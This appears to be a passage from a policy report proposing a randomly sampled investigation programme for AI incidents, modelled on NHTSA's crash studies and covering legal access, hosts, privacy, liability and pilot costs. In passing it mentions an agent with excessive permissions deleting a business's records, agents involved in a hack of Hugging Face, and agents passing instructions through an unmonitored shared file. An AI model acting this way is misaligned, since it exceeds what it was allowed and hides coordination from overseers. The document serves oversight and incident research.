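AI providers have more to lose by cooperating than the police do, because they would be handing over evidence about their own products, while a crash report reveals little about the police force that supplies it. CISS can also still function with five refusals out of 233, but an AI study could lose a third of the market if one of the three largest chatbot companies refused.

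### A government agency or a joint venture

CISS belongs to a government agency, so no carmaker can influence which crashes it investigates or what it publishes. Once technicians have removed personal details, anyone can use the data, including universities, insurers and the car industry, according to NHTSA's web page on the system. This openness allowed researchers at a private firm to find that CISS underestimated the severity of frontal crashes.

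A government agency depends on politicians for its money and priorities. Congress gave NHTSA an extra $150 million a year for crash data in 2025 and 2026, while CISS was expanding. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* requests no further supplement, although the agency expects to spend $98 million of the earlier money that year. It also plans to cut its full-time staff from 782 in 2025 to 544. Because its sample of sites is nested, CISS could shrink to fewer sites without losing national coverage, but its estimates would become less precise. Priorities can shift too. One task in NHTSA's *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) is to collect special crash data "in support of safety deregulatory activity".

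GIDAS is a joint venture of BASt and the car industry, and its investigation teams grew out of the Medical University of Hannover and the Technical University of Dresden. Carmakers help fund it because they use the results to design safer vehicles. The sampling plan limits their influence over which accidents the teams investigate, but funders can still affect what the teams record and who sees the data. BASt describes the data as a resource for carmakers, legislators, road planners and rescue services, but GIDAS does not seem to release public files as CISS does.

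An AI study should publish its coded data for anyone to reanalyse. Public access matters more for AI than for cars, because there are fewer companies and outsiders have fewer ways to check their products. The study could accept money from providers if they paid several years in advance into a common fund and had no say over the results.

### Learning and blame

People have a reason to keep quiet when an investigator wants to punish somebody, which makes it harder to learn from an incident. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, dams and pesticides. They conclude that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. For example, a company is unlikely to report its own mistakes voluntarily to an agency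 that can fine it.

One suggestion is to run separate reporting systems. The US aviation regulator has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. An AI version could have a similar voluntary channel and a separate one where citizens' reports trigger audits.

One of the aviation examples suggests that people report more when they have little to fear. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the regulator's reporting systems. The comparable figure for harm in American hospitals in 2008 was 14%. Nobody gets into trouble for hitting a bird, which may explain part of the difference, but bird strikes are also easier to notice than infections.

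Fear of blame hinders a sampled study less than a reporting system, because investigators draw cases from a log instead of waiting for people to come forward. It still matters when investigators ask why an incident happened, because the engineer who removed a safeguard or the manager who ignored a warning is often the only person who can explain that decision.

FMCSA, the US agency for truck and bus safety, plans to separate the two roles within one study. *Agency Information Collection Activities; New Information Collection* (2025) describes the plan, which covers at least 2,000 fatal crashes involving heavy trucks. State inspectors and crash investigators supply the physical evidence, while the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which doesn't regulate trucking companies, interviews the people and companies involved under a law that protects information collected for statistics. The final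 report will contain only aggregate, anonymised results.

### What the law lets an outsider obtain

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, request access to its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. These powers are for checking compliance or investigating systemic risks, so they don't clearly extend to a statistical study of ordinary incidents. Investigators also couldn't learn what happened to a model's users by testing the model.

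A more promising route starts from Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents. The AI Office could use the providers' records as a sampling frame and draw cases from them at random. The sample would cover only incidents that the provider had noticed and considered serious.

For high-risk systems, the Act also requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. These rules would help investigators a great deal, but they won't apply until the postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect.

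Researchers outside government get no such access under the AI Act. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which could help with chatbots built into those services. European users can demand a copy of their own data and pass it to a study, but the study would then cover only people who volunteer.

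American law grants fewer powers. Under the California and New York laws, state offices receive short reports. The expanded reporting that California's governor recommended in November 2026 would give the state more reports but no right to sample a provider's logs.

Automated driving is an exception. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver assistance system was on during the previous 30 seconds, such as those that killed someone or set off an air bag. Companies must file the first report on these crashes within five days, soon enough for investigators to inspect many of the vehicles. The agency estimates that 110 companies will file about 9,574 reports a year, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*.

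A legislature that wanted the same for other AI incidents would need to give the host of the study four powers:

- to see the complete log, or count its contents independently, so that it can draw the sample itself
- to order a provider to preserve the evidence for possible cases
- to obtain the records of the cases it selects
- to protect what it learns from disclosure

Without the first of these, a provider could leave embarrassing incidents out of the sampling frame, and the rest of the study would still look sound.

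### What voluntary access yielded at Anthropic

Until such a law exists, a study will depend on agreements with providers. A recent study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows what an agreement can achieve. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, ending on 29 October 2026. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

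Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

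Readers therefore know that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, but they can't check most of the reasoning. This is a serious limitation because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The access was still worth having. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out the difference. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that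 the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

Anthropic also gave METR access three months after METR had criticized one of its earlier reports. METR's review, published in May, found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

Redactions of this kind could remove the numbers most important to an incident study. Companies may regard the amount of use, broken down by product and model version, as a trade secret, but nobody can calculate an incident rate without it. The study and the providers should therefore agree on which tables will be published before any cases are selected. At a minimum, the study should be free to publish how many conversations the sampling frame contained, how many cases it selected, how many it lost and why, and the weighted results. A provider could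 still redact technical details from individual case files.

METR's work is also an imperfect precedent because it studied a company's research using staff interviews and internal statistics. It didn't need to read a random sample of users' conversations or contact the users. A provider might allow a study like METR's but refuse one that needed access to users and their conversations.

### Possible hosts for an AI study

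Five kinds of organisation could run the study.

| Host | How it would get evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Legal powers | Can include every provider in its territory | People hold back if it can also fine them |
| AI safety institute | Mostly voluntary agreements | Technical staff and experience with unreleased models | Providers can withdraw |
| Accident board | Legal powers, if a law creates it | Independent, and skilled at in-depth work | Usually chooses cases for their gravity |
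| University consortium | Contracts and users' consent | Free to publish and open to outside scrutiny | Depends on funders and on providers' goodwill |
| Providers under outside audit | Direct access | Cheap and fast, and the logs never leave the company | Each company classifies its own failures |

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations, much as transport accident boards do. This would fill a gap, but an agency that investigates only significant incidents can't tell how common their causes are. To find out, it would need a second department that investigates incidents chosen by a sampling plan.

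Auditing the providers' own investigations would avoid most access problems, but an auditor normally checks what the company has written down. To find harmful conversations that the company had classified as harmless, the auditor would have to draw and grade a random sample, which is much of the work of the study itself.

The best permanent arrangement would probably split the work, as the truck study does. A regulator would use its legal powers to secure the logs. A statistical body with no power to punish anyone would draw the sample, hold the case files and publish the results. University teams would investigate the cases. Competitors may be more willing to share data with a neutral body than with each other. Carmakers already pool safety data through an independent third party in a partnership with NHTSA called PARTS, which they use to study features such as automatic braking.

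A pilot would have to start without a new law, so a university consortium or a safety institute would have to run it with providers that volunteer. Those providers would probably have the best logs and the least to hide, so they may not be typical. The truck study has a similar weakness, because FMCSA chose the 30 participating states partly for their ability to investigate crashes, though it calls the sample nationally representative. If three providers volunteer for the pilot, its conclusions should be limited to those three.

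### Users' privacy

People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families. Investigators can ask for consent before they interview someone, but they have to read conversations before they know whom to ask. In the design from the earlier example, reviewers read 3,000 randomly selected unflagged conversations at each provider, nearly all of them harmless. With three providers, strangers would read about 9,000 such conversations.

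Investigators could reduce this intrusion by replacing names with codes and working on a secure system, as they would when reconstructing an incident. Asking every user for permission first would protect privacy more, but it would leave out those who refuse or don't answer, which would affect the estimates as described earlier. A representative sample therefore requires some loss of privacy, and providers should tell users about it in advance.

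AI incident data is also harder to publish safely than crash data. NHTSA argues that nobody is likely to identify one crash among the nearly seven million that police record each year if the data omit the date and place. But a long conversation about a divorce could identify the user even without a name. An AI study should publish the coded answers from each case file after checking that no rare combination of answers identifies anyone. It should let approved researchers read the transcripts, but only in a secure room.

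### Lawsuits against providers

A company's lawyers will worry that a case file concluding "the safeguard failed" could be used in court. In civil suits for damages, American law already bars the use of NTSB reports that give the agency's conclusions about an accident, though it still allows the factual evidence.

An AI study could adopt the same division. The law would protect the investigators' opinions, their estimates of what caused the harm, and what people told them in interviews. A company's original logs would remain available to a court, so it couldn't hide them by taking part. A bereaved family wouldn't have access to the investigators' opinions but could still demand the evidence.

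Some critics will say that this still protects companies too much, and they have a point when investigators find a dangerous fault that is still active. In those cases, the rules should require the team to warn the provider at once, and the regulator too if the provider doesn't act, even if this reduces future cooperation.

### Models that change before the results appear

NHTSA released the CISS data for 2023 in December 2024, according to Brophy. That delay does little harm when cars stay on the road for a decade or more, but providers replace AI models much faster.

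Publishing faster would solve part of this problem. METR released its assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, and FMCSA intends to release some of its findings before the final report. An AI study could publish rates by model version each quarter, as soon as reviewers had graded the conversations, and add the causes after finishing the interviews.

Many causes also remain after a model is updated. In the wholesaler's case, a newer version deleted records far less often, but the business still had an old backup and an agent with too many permissions. Findings about approval steps, backups and crisis lines should therefore remain useful after several updates. Only a continuing programme can show whether findings about a particular model's tendencies still hold, because those will go out of date quickly.

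### Why special investigations are still needed

A random sample would almost certainly miss a single catastrophe, just as it misses most rare types of crash.

The designers can improve on this by putting the gravest incidents in their own stratum and selecting all of them, so that each has a weight of 1. But this works only for incidents in the sampling frame. If criminals ran a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider's log would contain the attack. An unfamiliar kind of incident might also be missing from the frame because no definition covered it.

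NHTSA's special investigations fill such gaps for crashes, because investigators can look for unusual cases anywhere in the country and reach them quickly. One of the first such investigations in AI is METR's brief, independent study of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the hack of Hugging Face. No sampling plan would probably have selected that event, and it would have made no sense to wait for one.

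The two kinds of investigation are most useful together. Suppose a special investigation finds that several agents passed instructions to each other through a shared file that nobody monitored. The sampled study can then add a question about shared files to its form and measure how often this happens in ordinary incidents. Every provider should fix the problem if it turns up in 15% of them. If none of 300 sampled cases involve it, it is probably uncommon in such incidents, though it could still be dangerous. Both kinds of investigation should record cases in the same way so that their findings can be compared. According to its 2025 notice, NHTSA uses the same core variables and procedures for its special and sampled investigations.

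In its 2022 plan, NHTSA expected about 100 special investigations and 5,300 sampled ones a year. An AI programme should probably put a larger share of its effort into special investigations at first, because new hazards appear faster in AI than in cars.

### What a pilot would cost

In 2022, NHTSA estimated the cost of a crash investigation at $2,148 by dividing $11.6 million of fieldwork by the 5,400 sampled and special cases it planned for a year. The estimate is probably too low, because the agency's Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) completed only 2,781 cases in 2019. At that output, the $10.8 million for CISS contracts would come to about $3,900 per case.

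These figures leave out a good deal, including the computer system that stores the agency's crash data, for which it requested $22.8 million for 2027. That system also serves several other databases. NHTSA budgeted only $47,000 a year for the staff who draw the CISS sample and calculate the weights, less than half of one percent of the cost of fieldwork. A team with enough money for in-depth investigations can therefore also afford to select them properly.

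The truck study is more expensive. Congress appropriated $30 million for research into the causes of large truck crashes. If the study spent all of it on the minimum of 2,000 fatal crashes, it would spend $15,000 per crash, even though the states already investigate many of them.

A pilot study of AI incidents would have to start from nothing. The table shows a rough budget for 300 cases, 100 at each of three providers. The budget is based on an assumed cost of $125 per hour of skilled work, which is close to the average wage in NHTSA's estimate of what automated-driving companies spend on writing crash reports.

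| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading conversations to find cases | 18,000 conversations, 10 minutes each | $375,000 |
| Investigating cases | 300 cases, 80 hours each | $3,000,000 |
| Rerunning incidents | 1,000 runs per case, $1 per run | $300,000 |
| Management, statistics and publication | Four people for 18 months | $1,350,000 |
| Secure systems and legal agreements | Fixed sum | $1,500,000 |
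| **Total** | | **$6,525,000** |

That is about $22,000 per case, roughly ten times NHTSA's figure for a crash. The hours per case are the least certain assumption. If 100 cases fill a working year, a CISS technician spends roughly 18 hours on each crash, but follows a routine that the agency has refined for decades. The pilot would cost $5 million if an AI case took 40 hours and $9.5 million if it took 160. The budget excludes the providers' own staff time, which could be substantial.

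With weights like those in the earlier example, 300 cases would give about the same precision as 225 equally weighted ones. The team could estimate the share of flagged harmful conversations that had a given cause to within about 6.5 percentage points, but only for these three providers.

Special investigations would cost extra. One that took as much labour as METR's work at Anthropic would cost about $140,000, as much as six sampled cases. The whole pilot would still cost far less than running an accident board. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* requests $145 million for the year, plus $42 million to replace its offices and meeting centre.

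A cheaper pilot could start with automated driving. NHTSA already receives the crash reports, employs trained investigators and has a suitable form. It could draw 300 of the roughly 9,574 reports at random and investigate them for about $0.6 million to $1.2 million, assuming each investigation cost as much as one of an ordinary crash. The total would be somewhat higher if engineers had to analyse the driving software. NHTSA has previously drawn random samples from its national list of fatal crashes to study medium-sized trucks and pedestrians. In those studies, technicians mostly collected existing police files. For automated vehicles they would also need the companies' sensor recordings, so even this pilot would depend on what the companies kept and were willing to hand over.
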